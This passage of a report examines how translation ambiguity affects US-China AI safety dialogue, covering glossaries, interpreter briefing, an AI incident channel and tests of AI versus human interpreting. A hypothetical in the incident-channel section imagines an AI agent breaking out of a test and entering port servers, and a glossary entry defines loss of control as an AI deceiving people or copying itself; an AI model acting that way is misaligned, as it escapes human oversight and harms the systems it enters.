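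Readers cannot tell from context whether 安全 means "safety" or "security" when both meanings fit. Zhao Xingyu gives the example of a safety review of a self-driving car, in which the developer claims to have dealt with every dangerous situation it identified. An attacker could still install a false software update that changes how the car perceives the road. This is a security threat, and it invalidates the safety claim. If the documents call everything a 安全 problem, even expert reviewers with plenty of context may check whether the list of dangerous situations is complete and never ask who could tamper with the updates.

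Sheehan had even more context for the Party's clause about overseeing AI 安全. The clause is in a section on threats to public safety, near food, drugs and biological hazards, and the document deals with AI-generated content elsewhere. From this Sheehan concluded that the Party meant large-scale dangers rather than censorship. Official commentaries published over the following weeks emphasized different concerns, one focusing on jobs and privacy and another on the most advanced models. Sheehan still could not tell exactly which risks the Party had in mind, and an interpreter would have had only a few seconds to choose a translation.

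Context also gets lost after the meeting. Zhao Xingyu argues that an explanation can clear up a single conversation but doesn't help with the forms, checklists and databases where people keep using the ambiguous word. A dialogue's agenda and notes have the same problem. A ministry that reads "Agreed to exchange views on AI 安全" a month later may find it ambiguous, even if everyone in the room understood it.

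The officials in the room may need the most help with these terms but get the least. A scientist who hears 忠诚 (loyal) and silently corrects it to 忠实 (faithful) has no reason to interrupt, so the general in the next seat still thinks the model was disloyal.

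## Glossaries, briefings and meeting rules that reduce misunderstanding

Participants can prevent some of these misunderstandings before a meeting by writing down what they mean by the words they expect to use. American and Chinese experts have done this for nuclear weapons and, more recently, for AI.

### Two lists instead of one

The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) publish parallel glossaries, in which each side defines the same terms for itself. The work began at the ninth round of their dialogue, in Munich in February 2024. According to Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*, the teams discussed six terms there, including "autonomous weapons systems" and "human-machine interaction". They compared the definitions their governments' agencies had published and did not seek a compromise.

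A single agreed definition would be more useful in a treaty, but these experts cannot bind their governments, and they wanted to find their differences, which vague compromise wording would have hidden. Dong Ting, a Tsinghua participant, said, "It's about understanding why we define things differently" (Xu, 2025, *Dialogue turns spotlight on human-centered AI use*).

The first lists came out in August 2024. In February 2025 the teams met in Munich again and proposed 20 terms about AI risk, and each team defined nine of them, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025). Brookings added nine terms to the American list that March and one more on 20 January 2026. The last term was evidently "loss of control", since Tsinghua CISS posted its own entry for it on the same day.

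Neither list is official. The American experts draw on government publications where they can, but they say official policy overrides their definitions. The 14 members of the Chinese working group in 2024 included two retired senior colonels, two professors from the National University of Defense Technology and an expert on military law. None worked for an AI company, and most of the terms are military.

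### What the definitions reveal

| Term | American experts | Chinese experts |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Humans cannot direct or oversee an AI system, for example because it is misaligned or can deceive people, improve itself or copy itself | An AI system does not operate as humans intended, or humans cannot effectively oversee it and intervene |
| Meaningful human control | Operators make informed decisions, know enough to judge whether an attack is lawful, and have training on a tested weapon | Humans confirm the critical steps, such as verifying the target, before a strike |

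Suppose an AI agent deletes the wrong database and an engineer switches it off a minute later. This is a loss of control by the Chinese definition, because the system did not do what people intended. It probably isn't one by the American definition, because the engineer could stop it. Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025) also classes as loss of control cases where terrorists use AI to learn how to make chemical or nuclear weapons. American researchers would usually call that misuse, since the system is doing what its user asked. If the two governments promised to report every "loss of control", China would have more to report, and its officials might suspect the Americans of hiding incidents.

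Li Qiang, the military lawyer who wrote the Chinese entry, found no established definition in Chinese writing on AI. He started from the everyday meaning of 失控 (shīkòng, "out of control") and added two tests from international law for when a state controls an armed group: whether the state organises or plans the group's military actions, and whether it directly ordered a particular act. Lawyers use these tests to decide who is responsible, while engineers who ask about control usually want to know whether anyone can switch the system off.

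Tsinghua CISS's *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024) includes a note from the Chinese group that scholars invented the phrase "meaningful human control" and that it is not an official military term. The American definition also comes from a think tank. An officer who clicks "confirm" at each step without knowing what the target is might satisfy the Chinese definition but not the American one. An interpreter would translate the phrase word for word, so listeners would not notice that the two definitions differ.

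The definitions of autonomous weapons differ even more. The American experts include any weapon that can select and attack targets by itself once activated. The Chinese group quotes a government paper that would ban only "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, which it defines by five features, including that nobody can stop the weapon once it has started and that it can learn in ways people do not predict. A Chinese offer to ban unacceptable autonomous weapons would therefore exclude almost any weapon that people can switch off.

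The lists also show where a term has no exact equivalent. American officers use "decision point" for the moment when a commander expects to make a key decision, but the nearest Chinese concept the group could find was decision-making in general.

Experts on the same side can also disagree about a term. The American list defines "existential risk" as the risk of an event that does lasting harm to at least a fifth of humanity, or that leaves at least half of the world's infrastructure or livable environment unusable, even temporarily. The experts took these thresholds from a book on American defence planning in the 1960s. AI researchers usually mean human extinction or an equally permanent disaster by the term. A Chinese official who learned it from this list would underestimate what the scientists at Oxford meant in 2023 when they warned of "an existential risk to humanity".

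A glossary can contain translation mistakes. The Chinese entry on loss of control describes what terrorists might do if weapons knowledge "is not effectively controlled" (如不能有效管控). The English version translates this as "without insufficient management", which reverses the meaning.

### The nuclear glossary of 2008

American and Chinese scientists had been discussing nuclear arms control for almost 20 years when they decided to write a glossary. They had interpreters, bilingual participants and long friendships. Yet they write in the preface to the National Academies' *English-Chinese, Chinese-English Nuclear Security Glossary* that the two sides often interpreted terms differently, apart from the difficulty of translation.

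Five Americans and ten Chinese worked on a glossary of nuclear terms from 2006 to 2007, and another 16 experts reviewed the draft. It covers about 1,000 terms, and most entries simply pair an English term with a Chinese one. Where a word had several equivalents in the other language, the teams tried to write a common definition in both. They listed more than one meaning where, for example, soldiers and diplomats used the same words differently. "Nuclear weapon" needed four definitions, according to Physics Today's *US, China settle on nuclear terms* (2009).

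One of the hardest terms was "assassin's mace" (杀手锏, shāshǒujiǎn), which American analysts use for a Chinese strategy of defeating a stronger enemy with a sudden technological blow. The Chinese team dismissed it as American jargon until they learned that Jiang Zemin, the former president, had used it in a speech. The definition the two teams agreed on describes a metal weapon and a metaphor for a special skill used at a critical moment, but leaves out the military strategy. Parallel definitions would have kept that meaning, which was why the Americans cared about the term.

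Even the glossary's title is ambiguous in Chinese, because 安全 (ānquán) can mean either "safety" or "security". The English title refers to nuclear security, but a Chinese reader could take 核安全术语 to mean "nuclear safety terms".

Wheeler (2014) gives the best account of whether the glossary helped in *Track 1.5/2 Security Dialogues with China*, a paper for an American defence research institute. He thinks discussing the definitions was useful, but that a sentence or so cannot adequately explain a concept such as deterrence. He could not tell what status the glossary had in China or whether it had corrected any Chinese misperceptions of American nuclear policy. However, Chinese participants told the Americans several times that the experience had made China willing to chair an official glossary group for the five recognised nuclear powers. The five governments delivered that glossary in 2015,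 and the National Academies credit the scientists' project with leading to it. This is the clearest sign that an unofficial glossary can influence governments, although the process took nine years and the evidence rests partly on what participants told each other.

### What a glossary cannot do

People can know exactly what a word means to the other side and still reject the idea. Four years after the nuclear glossary came out, American analysts went to Beijing and discussed "strategic stability". Wheeler reports that most of the Chinese experts equated the term with equal nuclear forces and mutually assured destruction, which they considered Cold War legacies that did not suit China. The American AI list now defines strategic stability as a temporary condition in which neither side has a rational reason to use force first. Chinese readers can learn from this definition what the Americans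 mean, but it gives no reason for China to accept strategic stability as a goal.

The choice of terms can also be political. A commentary from Tsinghua CISS argues that American talk of "existential risks" from "frontier models" makes American companies look like both the source of the danger and essential partners in controlling it. China instead calls AI safety a "global public good", which supports its case that a few countries should not monopolise the rules. A glossary can include both countries' terms, but negotiators still have to agree on which to use in the agenda.

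AI vocabulary also changes faster than experts can define it. The American list gained ten terms in its first 17 months, but it still has no entries for alignment, weights, reward hacking or sandbagging. It also lacks "super intelligence", which is now the American government's name for AI.

Simultaneous interpreters have no time to look up definitions while someone is speaking, so they need to know the glossary's terms before the meeting starts.

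### Preparing the interpreters

Nobody appears to have tested which preparations work best in AI safety talks, so most of them are justified by common sense and by research on interpreting in other settings. The easiest is to send interpreters the slides, the speakers' notes and a list of terms about a week ahead. In the comparison by Zhao and Pöchhacker, the interpreter was more accurate but less fluent with the script in the booth. Reading the script beforehand should bring much of the benefit without adding a task in the booth, though Zhao and Pöchhacker did not test this.

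The list is more useful if it includes a one-sentence explanation of each term and any likely mistakes. For "agent", it could give 智能体 (zhìnéngtǐ) as the recommended translation and mark 代理人 (dàilǐrén) as one to avoid. It should also include names, acronyms and the main numbers speakers plan to announce.

A bilingual researcher can then spend an hour with the interpreters, having them interpret the hardest slides aloud rather than lecturing them. Correcting their interpretations reveals misunderstandings they did not know they had. This also takes much less of the researcher's time than interpreting the whole meeting.

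Speakers often finish their slides the night before or do not want an unpublished result to circulate. Organisers can let the interpreters read a paper copy at the venue and collect it afterwards. Withholding the material from interpreters protects very little, since they will hear all of it the next day.

Interpreting is still a strain even with preparation. Gile's interpreters made serious mistakes in the Kodak speech even though he had translated its only technical term for them. Slower speech helps. In the linear probe example, the interpreter needed 20 seconds to catch up after two difficult terms when the speaker talked at 150 words a minute. At 120 words a minute, the interpreter would need only eight seconds. A 20-minute talk would then take 25 minutes, unless the speaker cut some of it.

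Few speakers can keep to an unfamiliar pace when they are excited about their work. Organisers do better to ask them to shorten their scripts by a fifth and to have the chair signal when they go too fast.

### Rules for the meeting

The most useful rule is probably for listeners to restate important points in their own words before the meeting moves on, so the speaker can confirm or correct them. Pilots repeat a controller's instructions for a similar reason, but repeating the same words catches only mishearing. If an American asks, "So you agree to report 安全 incidents?" and a Chinese official says yes, they may still mean different things, because 安全 can mean either "safety" or "security". Asking about an example works better: "If a thief copied a model and it did no damage, would you report that?"

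With a consecutive interpreter, a 20-second restatement takes 40 seconds, and the answer takes further time. Restating every remark would take too long, but it is worth doing for promises, numbers and objections.

Written summaries can catch some misunderstandings that restatement misses. At the end of each session, a bilingual note-taker can put the main points on one page in English and Chinese, without names if the Chatham House Rule applies. Participants correct the page before they leave. A general who kept quiet about an unfamiliar term during the discussion can read the page slowly and ask a colleague about the term. People who were not at the meeting can also check one version against the other when a phrase is ambiguous.

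For difficult questions, the chair can give each language group 20 minutes to talk alone and then ask someone from each group to report back. People who struggle in English can argue at their normal speed, and colleagues can help them phrase an objection. But the person reporting back may soften or drop a minority view, and dividing by language usually means dividing by country. Putting these discussions on the programme at least makes them look less like secret consultations. They work better for questions on which each side needs to collect its own expertise, such as how its military would react to a malfunction, than for finding new ideas.

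In official talks, each delegation's interpreter usually translates what that delegation says, while the other side's interpreter listens and can object to mistakes. Two interpreters with different loyalties are unlikely to make the same error in one side's favor, but both may be unfamiliar with technical terms such as "linear probe". A non-profit that can afford only one interpreter could ask a bilingual participant from each side to listen for mistakes during the most sensitive session.

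### The AI incident channel

Most of these measures take time, and an urgent warning about an AI system may not allow for them. The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for such warnings, but they have described it differently. According to Stanciuc, the Americans first proposed that the governments tell each other about AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events. Xinhua reported an agreement on "AI-related incidents", without specifying how serious they had to be. Bessent later said that either government should be able to alert the other to a serious incident involving its own "SI" models.

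If a Chinese gang used an American model to attack a Chinese bank, Bessent's wording suggests that Washington would send the warning, although Beijing would probably know first. Xinhua's wording would let either government send it. According to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), as of 17 November the governments had not said publicly who would staff the channel, what they would have to report or what should happen after an alert.

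A warning has to make clear whether something is a malfunction or an attack. In *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), Xiao Qian of Tsinghua CISS fears that governments will increasingly see system failures as hostile acts. In one exercise described by CISS, participants considered what would happen if military AI misidentified a civilian ship, and worried that countries had no standard way to communicate about such an incident.

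Even the announcements about the dialogue have changed in translation. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes Bessent as saying that it should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". Sputnik's *美财政部长：美国和中国启动新一轮人工智能对话* (2026), a Chinese report from Russia's state news agency, renders this as misunderstandings "between the two sides" and translates "SI" as 人工智能, "artificial intelligence". Both choices are reasonable for a news report, but "our two systems" could mean two political systems or two AI systems, and a Chinese reader would not know that the English was unclear.

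### How the Washington-Moscow hotline handled language

The hotline that the United States and the Soviet Union opened in 1963 carried written messages rather than voice calls. The Americans wrote in English, the Soviets wrote in Russian, and the receiving side translated each message.

This meant that the receiving government always had the sender's exact words and could check them again, which it could not have done after a telephone call through an interpreter. During the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967, a Soviet message threatened "necessary actions", including military ones. Llewellyn Thompson, the American ambassador to Moscow, was in the White House and checked the Russian text to make sure that "military" was the right translation.

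The same arrangement would suit the AI channel. Each government could write in its own language and attach an unofficial translation, with the original prevailing if they differ. The receiving side would still make its own translation, and could then ask about any words where the two translations differ.

### Translating an urgent warning

Suppose an American company's AI agent breaks out of a test and enters computers at a Chinese port. An official in Washington drafts this message: "We have had a safety incident. We lost control of an SI agent, and it compromised servers at the port of Tianjin. We have now contained it."

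| Draft wording | Possible problem in Chinese | Plainer wording |
|---|---|---|
| "a safety incident" | 安全事件 is also the normal term for a security incident, such as a cyberattack | "No person or government ordered this." |
| "lost control" | 失控 may mean only that the system behaved wrongly | "For six hours, nobody could stop it." |
| "an SI agent" | 超级智能 (chāojí zhìnéng, "superintelligence") suggests a far more powerful system, and 代理人 suggests a human representative | "an AI program that acts without a person approving each step" |
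| "compromised servers" | 入侵 (rùqīn) is the usual word for breaking into a computer, but also means "invade" | "It entered the servers. We do not know whether it changed anything." |
| "contained it" | 遏制 (èzhì) is also the word for containing a rival country | "At 09:40 Beijing time, we shut down every copy we know of." |

The plainer message is longer but easier to translate, and it would be clearer to an American official who knew nothing about AI. It separates what the sender knows from what the sender doesn't. It could still be false, because a government that had launched an attack might claim that nobody had ordered it. The Chinese side would have to judge whether it was true from other evidence, such as whether the agent stopped at 09:40.

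Translation would also take time. A careful translator might manage 300 words an hour, so a 150-word warning would take half an hour, plus the time a colleague needs to check it. An agent that was still running could reach many more computers by then.

The governments could save most of that time by agreeing on a form in both languages beforehand. It might ask:

- Is the system still running?
- Can its operators stop it?
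- Did a person or government order what it did?
- Which computers or places has it reached?
- What should the receiving government do, and by when?

The sender would answer the first three questions with "yes", "no" or "unknown", and the receiver could read the answers at once in its own language. Translators would then only need to translate the details. The United States and Russia have long used agreed formats for arms control notifications. Writing the AI form would be a good use of the glossary work, since the two sides would have to agree before an emergency on what "stop" and "order" mean.

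Hotline operators regularly sent each other test messages, and the American messages included passages from literature. A test of the AI channel could go further by having one government describe a made-up incident and the other reply in its own language with what it thought had happened and what it would do next. If the reply mistook a runaway test program for an American attack, the two governments could correct the wording while the mistake was still harmless.

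## How AI interpreting works and how it compares with human interpreters

Glossaries and briefings help organisers who already have interpreters, but many organisers cannot afford any. Staff at the World Health Organization (WHO) who had too little money for their multilingual meetings asked whether an AI service could interpret instead. WHO's interpreters tested one called Wordly and advised against using it in meetings with outsiders (*Report on WORDLY AI Interpretation*, 2025). A year later, most event organisers in a survey rated AI above human interpreters.

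These verdicts conflict less than they seem to, because the quality of machine interpreting (live speech translation by an AI system) depends heavily on the product, the test date and the kind of speech.

### A chain of programs or a single model

Most AI interpreting services link three programs. The first transcribes the speech, the second translates the text, and the third reads the translation aloud in a synthetic voice. Services that only show captions stop after the second. Each program works from the previous one's output, so an early mistake usually remains in the final translation.

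The first three errors below come from Ding's tests of English-Chinese systems. The last comes from a Polish-English test in *Experimenting with Machine Interpreting in the PL-EN Language Pair* (Korybski, Figiel and colleagues, 2026).

| What people said | What came out | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| "raw computing power" | 有规则的计算能力, "computing power that has rules" | Recognition turned "raw" into "rule" |
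| "thank you for having me", then "Not at all" from the other speaker | 感谢没有让我亲自出席, "thanks for not making me attend in person" | The system ran two speakers together |
| "that march has just been constant" | 三月, the month of March | Recognition was correct, but translation chose the wrong meaning |
| A sentence about a woman's suicide | "Dot", then the sentence | The system read out a punctuation mark |

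According to WHO's interpreters, a regional accent mainly affects recognition, a figure of speech mainly affects translation, and a name can go wrong at all three steps. In their test, a Chinese phrase for "stratified health" came out in every language as "airplane health". The likely cause is a recognition error, because 分级 (fēnjí, "graded") sounds much like 飞机 (fēijī, "airplane").

In the other design, a single model translates speech directly into speech. *Simultaneous Interpreting and AI Text-Mediated Output* (Ioannidis, 2026) describes it as an encoder that processes the incoming sound, linked to a decoder that produces the other language from it. Such a model can in principle use the speaker's tone of voice, which a written transcript loses. For example, tone may be the only thing that shows whether "You've finished the tests" is a statement or a question. Fora Soft's *AI simultaneous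 interpretation enabling real-time language translation during video conferences*, a software company's guide, names OpenAI's GPT-Realtime-Translate and Google's Gemini 3.5 Live Translate as systems of this kind. None of the comparisons described below tested either system.

### Waiting or guessing

Like a human interpreter, an AI system has to choose between waiting and guessing. One simple rule is to stay a fixed number of words behind the speaker. For example, the Chinese sentence 我们将对所有前沿模型进行评估, "we will evaluate all frontier models", has eight words, with the verb at the end. A system that stays three words behind has to produce its third English word, "evaluate", after receiving only 我们将对所有前沿, "we will toward all frontier". It can either guess the verb or wait about a second and a half for it. More flexible systems decide from moment to moment whether they have received enough to continue.

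Waiting improves the translation but slows the conversation. Fora Soft puts the usual delay at one to three seconds, about the same as a human interpreter's. WHO's interpreters found that Wordly sometimes lagged by more than 32 seconds. In that time, a speaker talking at 150 words a minute says another 80 words, so an official who wants to object is about four sentences late. Because of the lag, Wordly also sometimes failed to interpret the last sentences of a speech.

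Captions allow a compromise between speed and accuracy, since the system can show a first guess and correct it a moment later. But some people will read the first version and look away before the correction appears. Ding scored only the final text on the screen, so the scores below don't reflect the delay or any errors the system later corrected.

Fantinuoli would like systems to monitor how confident they are. When confidence is low, a system could ask the speaker to repeat something, leave it out, or add a hedge such as "approximately". A good interpreter would ask. In a negotiation over numbers, however, adding "approximately" when the speaker didn't say it would itself be a mistake.

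### Giving the system terms in advance

Some services let organisers supply a list of names and terms. In a chain, the list can help the recognition program transcribe "sandbagging" rather than "sand bags in", and it can make the translation program use the organisers' chosen Chinese terms. A system built on a large language model can also be given the speaker's whole paper, much as an interpreter reads it the night before. Other products offer less, and Wordly told WHO's interpreters that they could not train its tool.

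Speakers also use names that nobody put on the list. In the Polish test, one system produced "Marlone Branda", apparently because Polish adds case endings to foreign names and the system kept them. A fixed list can also cause errors. If it requires "agent" to be translated as 智能体 (zhìnéngtǐ), an AI agent, the system will use the same word for "nerve agents" in a session on chemical weapons. A language model that can depart from the list may avoid this, but organisers should test it on the hardest sentences before relying on it. None of the comparisons below measured how much preparation helps.

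### The best English-Chinese test

Ding's test is the most useful for talks between American and Chinese experts. In February 2026, Ding ran five products (Tencent Meeting, Microsoft Teams, Youdao, iFlyrec and Doubao) on the speech by Rishi Sunak and the interview with Dario Amodei. Fourteen professional interpreters and 12 advanced students interpreted the same recordings into Chinese. Two experienced interpreters then scored the errors, counting five minor ones as one major one, so a lower score is better.

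| Recording | Best AI score | Interpreters it beat, out of 26 |
|---|---|---|
| Sunak's speech, first part | 7.0 | 22 |
| Sunak's speech, second part | 7.0 | 21 |
| Amodei's interview, first part | 14.4 | 3 |
| Amodei's interview, second part | 14.4 | 10 |

The best system did better than most of the human interpreters on a prepared speech. On the interview, the professionals averaged 7.9 and 9.1, well ahead of every system. Two of the five systems did worse than all 26 interpreters on both recordings, so the choice of product mattered a great deal. Ding anonymised the products, so organisers cannot use the results to choose one.

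People and machines also made different errors. In the second part of Sunak's speech, the eight best interpreters left out an average of about ten small details, while the best system left out none. But the system seriously distorted the meaning four times, compared with an average of 1.2 times for those interpreters.

Better speech recognition would help more with speeches than with discussion. Recognition mistakes caused four of the best system's five major errors in that part of the speech, but only two of its 11 in the first part of the interview. In most of the other errors, the system recognized the words correctly but got their meaning wrong. The systems also copied Amodei's false starts and repeated "you know" into Chinese, while interpreters tidied them up.

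The test has several weaknesses. With only one speech and one interview, Ding cannot tell whether the systems did poorly on the interview because it was unscripted or for another reason, such as its speed. Ding was one of the two markers, and both knew some of the interpreters. The interpreters learned the topic only on arrival, whereas the organisers of a well-run dialogue would have sent them slides beforehand. Both speakers had standard native accents, which are easier for the systems than a Chinese scientist's English would be. Ding also did not test interpreting from Chinese into English.

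Even so, the contrast probably matters for AI safety talks. A scientist's prepared presentation resembles Sunak's speech, though with far more technical terms, and the debate that follows resembles the interview, with more people interrupting. An organiser with no interpreters could reasonably offer AI interpreting for the presentation, but it would be a much worse choice for the debate.

### What journalists understood

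Error counts don't measure how much listeners understand. *Understanding AI interpreting in context* (Matsushita, 2026) adapted Reithofer's comprehension test for 56 current and former journalists in Japan. They watched a 12-minute speech by Simon Stiell, the UN's climate chief, who spoke clear English at about 112 words a minute. Half heard one of Japan's top interpreters, and half heard the February 2025 version of KUDO's AI Speech Translator.

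The group with the human interpreter answered an average of 4.5 out of ten questions correctly, and the group with AI answered 3.7. The gap was wide on a question about what the G7 countries had promised, which 68% of the interpreter group and 29% of the AI group answered correctly. When asked to explain what Japanese business leaders had told Stiell, 64% of the AI group and 46% of the interpreter group said they didn't know. Some listeners found the AI voice flat and mechanical, which made it harder to tell the main points from the details.

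The AI group did better on two questions. Stiell said "clean energy boom" four times, and the AI translated it literally each time. The interpreter chose more elegant Japanese, and only 25% of that group picked "growth of the clean energy industry", compared with 64% of the AI group. The interpreter also shortened "national climate plans" to NDC after the first mention. A good interpreter's polish can therefore make a speech harder to understand, especially when listeners need to recognise a fixed term.

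The overall difference comes from one speech, and Matsushita did not test whether it could be due to chance. The system was also nearly two years old by December 2026. More importantly for organisers, no group listened to the original English. Reithofer showed that a good interpreter can beat English as a lingua franca, and Matsushita found that a top interpreter beat AI. Neither result shows whether a less fluent listener understands more from AI interpreting or from the English itself, which are the two options for a dialogue that can't afford interpreters.

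### Errors in Polish, Greek and the six UN languages

Korybski and colleagues ran their test in Warsaw in June 2025, at a live lecture on Japanese history and culture followed by questions. In samples of about 2,070 words, two EU-accredited interpreters made 11 errors and two students made 27. Two commercial systems, whose makers asked not to be named, made 53 and 51.

The AI systems failed worst when the lecturer corrected a sentence partway through. The lecturer began a quotation with "America is", apologised, and changed it to "The Pacific is our ocean". The accredited interpreters gave the corrected sentence. One AI system produced only the Polish word for "one", and the other produced Polish that means "America is sorry. Please circumnavigate the Pacific, it is our ocean." Negotiators often correct themselves while working out a compromise aloud, so this weakness matters more in a negotiation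 than in a lecture.

Ioannidis compared the official Greek interpretation of three European Parliament speeches from November 2025 with an AI translation by DeepL, and found fewer errors in the AI translation. The speeches totalled 2,152 English words.

| Type of error | Interpreters | DeepL |
|---|---|---|
| Omissions | 31 | 0 |
| Wrong or shifted meaning | 8 | 10 |
| Terminology | 2 | 5 |
| Links between ideas | 7 | 2 |
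| Tone and suitability | 0 | 11 |
| Published total | 49 | 28 |

The interpreters' rows add up to 48, one fewer than the published total. DeepL had a large advantage because it worked from complete transcripts with no time pressure, so its result shows roughly what the translation step can do under ideal conditions. The interpreters made four major errors and DeepL made three. One person classified all the errors and treated the interpreters' changes of tone as deliberate choices, which helps explain their zero in that row. Some of those changes would worry a diplomat. When a speaker thanked the European Commission "for being here", the interpreter added "at least", which made the criticism of the absent Council clearer in Greek than the speaker had made it.

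WHO's interpreters reported the worst results for AI. They tested the AI tool Wordly on speeches from the 2024 World Health Assembly in six languages and set a pass mark of 75%. Only one of the 90 interpretations, from English into French, passed. The average score was 46%, and interpretation into Chinese had the lowest average, at 40%. They also found that every interpretation contained at least one error that could embarrass the organisation or a speaker. For example, a fall in maternal deaths "by about 70%" became a fall "to about 70%" in French and Russian.

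The interpreters had deliberately chosen difficult speeches, half of them very fast, and they were judging a product that might replace them. They did not mark human interpretations the same way, so nobody knows how many would have passed. But an error like "to about 70%" doesn't depend on the marker's opinion.

### The accuracy illusion

Fantinuoli uses the term "accuracy illusion" for systems that score well on standard tests but fail in live conversation. Fantinuoli's example is an imagined business meeting in which the system gets every figure and name right but lags two turns behind and can't identify which proposal "this proposal" refers to. It also loses the cues that show whether a decision is tentative or final. After interruptions and confusion, everyone goes back to English.

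Part of the problem is how engineers measure accuracy. BLEU, a common score, counts the words and short phrases that a translation shares with a reference translation. Suppose the reference is "We cannot agree to publish the test results." A system that produces "We can agree to publish the test results" matches seven of the eight words but reverses the meaning. "Releasing the findings is unacceptable to us" is correct but matches only two. Newer measures handle such cases better, and Ding notes that their scores agree fairly well with those of human judges overall. An interpreter who summarises can still score lower on them, even when nothing important is lost.

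Apple engineers Sperber, de Seyssel and colleagues (2025) share part of this criticism. In *Toward Machine Interpreting*, they describe current systems as impressively accurate but static, meaning that they don't adapt to the situation as human interpreters do.

The idea is persuasive, but there is less evidence for it than its name suggests. Fantinuoli cites the Polish and Japanese tests as signs that live performance is poor. But the Polish systems made far more errors than the interpreters, so they don't show that an accurate system can still fail its users. Ding's best system is a better example, because its overall score on Sunak's speech didn't reflect several serious distortions. None of these tests involved two people who had to rely on an AI system to understand each other, which is the situation that worries Fantinuoli most.

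### Evidence in favour of AI

Some developers and researchers have reported that AI interprets at or near human level. According to Ding, Cheng and colleagues reported in 2024 that an English-Chinese system matched human interpreters, mostly on unprepared speech. They took their human standard from earlier research rather than having interpreters work on the same recordings. ByteDance, the maker of Doubao, advertised a 2025 model as having accuracy close to that of human interpreters and a three-second delay. In a 2026 comparison by Pan and Seeber, four systems covered more of what speakers said than professional interpreters did, though the automatic measure may have counted sensible shortening by interpreters as omission. The comparison used prepared conference discussions, which Ding's results also suggest AI interprets well.

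Event organisers are even more enthusiastic about AI interpreting. Wordly's *As AI Concerns Grow, 66% of Organizations Now Say AI Translation Outperforms* (2026) reports a survey of 205 people who run meetings at large American and British organisations. Two-thirds said AI gave better quality than human interpreters, and a quarter preferred the interpreters. Wordly, which sells AI interpreting, paid for the survey. An organiser who speaks only English also can't judge the quality of what Chinese listeners heard.

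But these organisers may be right about their own meetings. In the same survey, 95% found AI cheaper and easier to set up, and at many company events the alternative is no interpreting at all. Listeners are better off catching most of a sales presentation than none. The products have also improved quickly. WHO's interpreters used speeches from 2024 and published their results in 2025, and even Ding's systems were ten months old by December 2026. The best current systems are probably better than these tests show, but it would take a new test to find out by how much.

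### Which sentences are wrong

An hour of speech at 150 words a minute contains 9,000 words, or 450 sentences of 20 words each. If an AI system interprets 95% of those sentences adequately, it interprets about 22 inadequately. This may not matter if those 22 are jokes, thanks and remarks about the schedule.

Suppose instead that the outcome of the meeting depends on ten of the sentences, such as those stating an offer, two conditions and a deadline. If errors occur at random, the chance that all ten are interpreted adequately is 0.95 to the tenth power, or about 60%, which leaves about a 40% chance that at least one is wrong. To have a 95% chance of getting all ten right, the system would need to interpret about 99.5% of sentences adequately.

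Errors are more common in harder sentences, and the important sentences are likely to be among these. When people make offers, they often speak without a script, correct themselves halfway through, and include numbers and conditions. If the system gets only 90% of such sentences right, the chance that it gets ten in a row right is about 35%.

Human interpreters wouldn't reach 99.5% either. In the second part of Sunak's speech, which lasted about seven and a half minutes, the eight best interpreters averaged nearly three major errors each, and the best AI system made five. Human interpreters can also recognize that a sentence is an offer and ask the speaker to repeat it, an advantage that these error counts don't measure. With either kind of interpreting, the chair should have participants restate the ten sentences but doesn't need to do this for most of the other 440.

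### Captions, prompts and reading

AI can help with smaller jobs even where it isn't good enough to interpret the discussion. The simplest is captioning English speech in English, which needs only speech recognition and so avoids translation errors. A Chinese participant who reads English well but struggles to follow it by ear can glance at the screen for a missed word. Captions also help participants remember exact wording, because the last few lines stay visible.

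Live captions will work less well for some speakers than for others. CNTI (2025), a research group on news and technology, warns that AI tools transcribe only a limited range of English accents mostly correctly. The speakers who most need captions to be understood may therefore get the worst ones. Even with Amodei's standard American accent, one of Ding's systems mistook "engineering leads" for "engineering leaks" and produced a Chinese sentence about an information leak at Anthropic. Showing the English beside the Chinese would let participants who read both find the source of such an error. Reading also takes attention away from listening, and Ding points out that researchers still need to study how audiences cope with live subtitles.

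Interpreters can use the same technology to get prompts in the booth. When a researcher says "our linear probe flagged sandbagging in three point seven percent of runs", the screen can show 3.7% and 线性探针 (xiànxìng tànzhēn), a Chinese term for "linear probe". The students in the experiment by Desmet and colleagues made far fewer mistakes with numbers when they had such a screen. Antonyan (2026) says in a promotional article, *Built to assist, not replace*, that more than 3,000 interpreters in 18 countries use Intercall, a commercial product that shows live transcripts and translations. The interpreter still decides what to say and can ignore a prompt that makes no sense. But the screen is one more thing to read, and an interpreter who trusts it may repeat a wrong number.

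AI translation is probably most useful before the meeting, when there is less time pressure. American participants can use it to read Chinese papers and policy documents that no one has translated, which would reduce the imbalance between what the two sides have read. Quality should be better than in live interpreting, since the system has the whole text and makes no speech recognition errors. Caution is still warranted, because DeepL made three major errors in about 2,150 words, and at that rate an 8,000-word paper would have about 11.

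A reader who has time can check an AI translation by having a second system translate the important passages and comparing the results, or by sending the most puzzling sentences to a Chinese colleague. The reader can also ask for the original word wherever it has more than one possible English translation. For example, "safety or security (安全)" is awkward to read, but it lets an American reader know to ask in the meeting which one is meant.

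## Confidentiality, undetected errors and trust when AI translates sensitive talks

An American who pastes a published Chinese paper into an AI translator reveals little more than an interest in the subject. But using a phone to translate a colleague's remarks at a closed meeting sends confidential words to a company that never agreed to the meeting's rules. Errors are also harder to catch in speech, because the conversation moves on before anyone can compare the translation with the original.

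### From the microphone to the provider

Suppose a small organisation uses an online service to interpret a closed meeting. A laptop sends the sound over the internet to the provider. Encryption protects it on the way, but the provider's computers normally have to decrypt it to recognise the words. The provider may then send the text to a second company's translation model, and the translation to a third company's synthetic voice. By the time listeners receive the translation on their phones, there may be copies in the provider's logs, in the organiser's account and on the phone of anyone who took a screenshot.

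Ordinary software settings can expose a meeting without any spying. Clifford Chance's *Generative AI tools in the boardroom* (2026), a law firm's advice to companies, warns that software may save a transcript where too many people can open it, or share it with everyone on the invitation. Thomas and Pregasen (2026), in *AI Meeting Assistants*, add that these tools can build searchable archives of past meetings. A stolen archive is easier to exploit than a stolen notebook because the thief can search for "loss of control" and see what everybody said about it.

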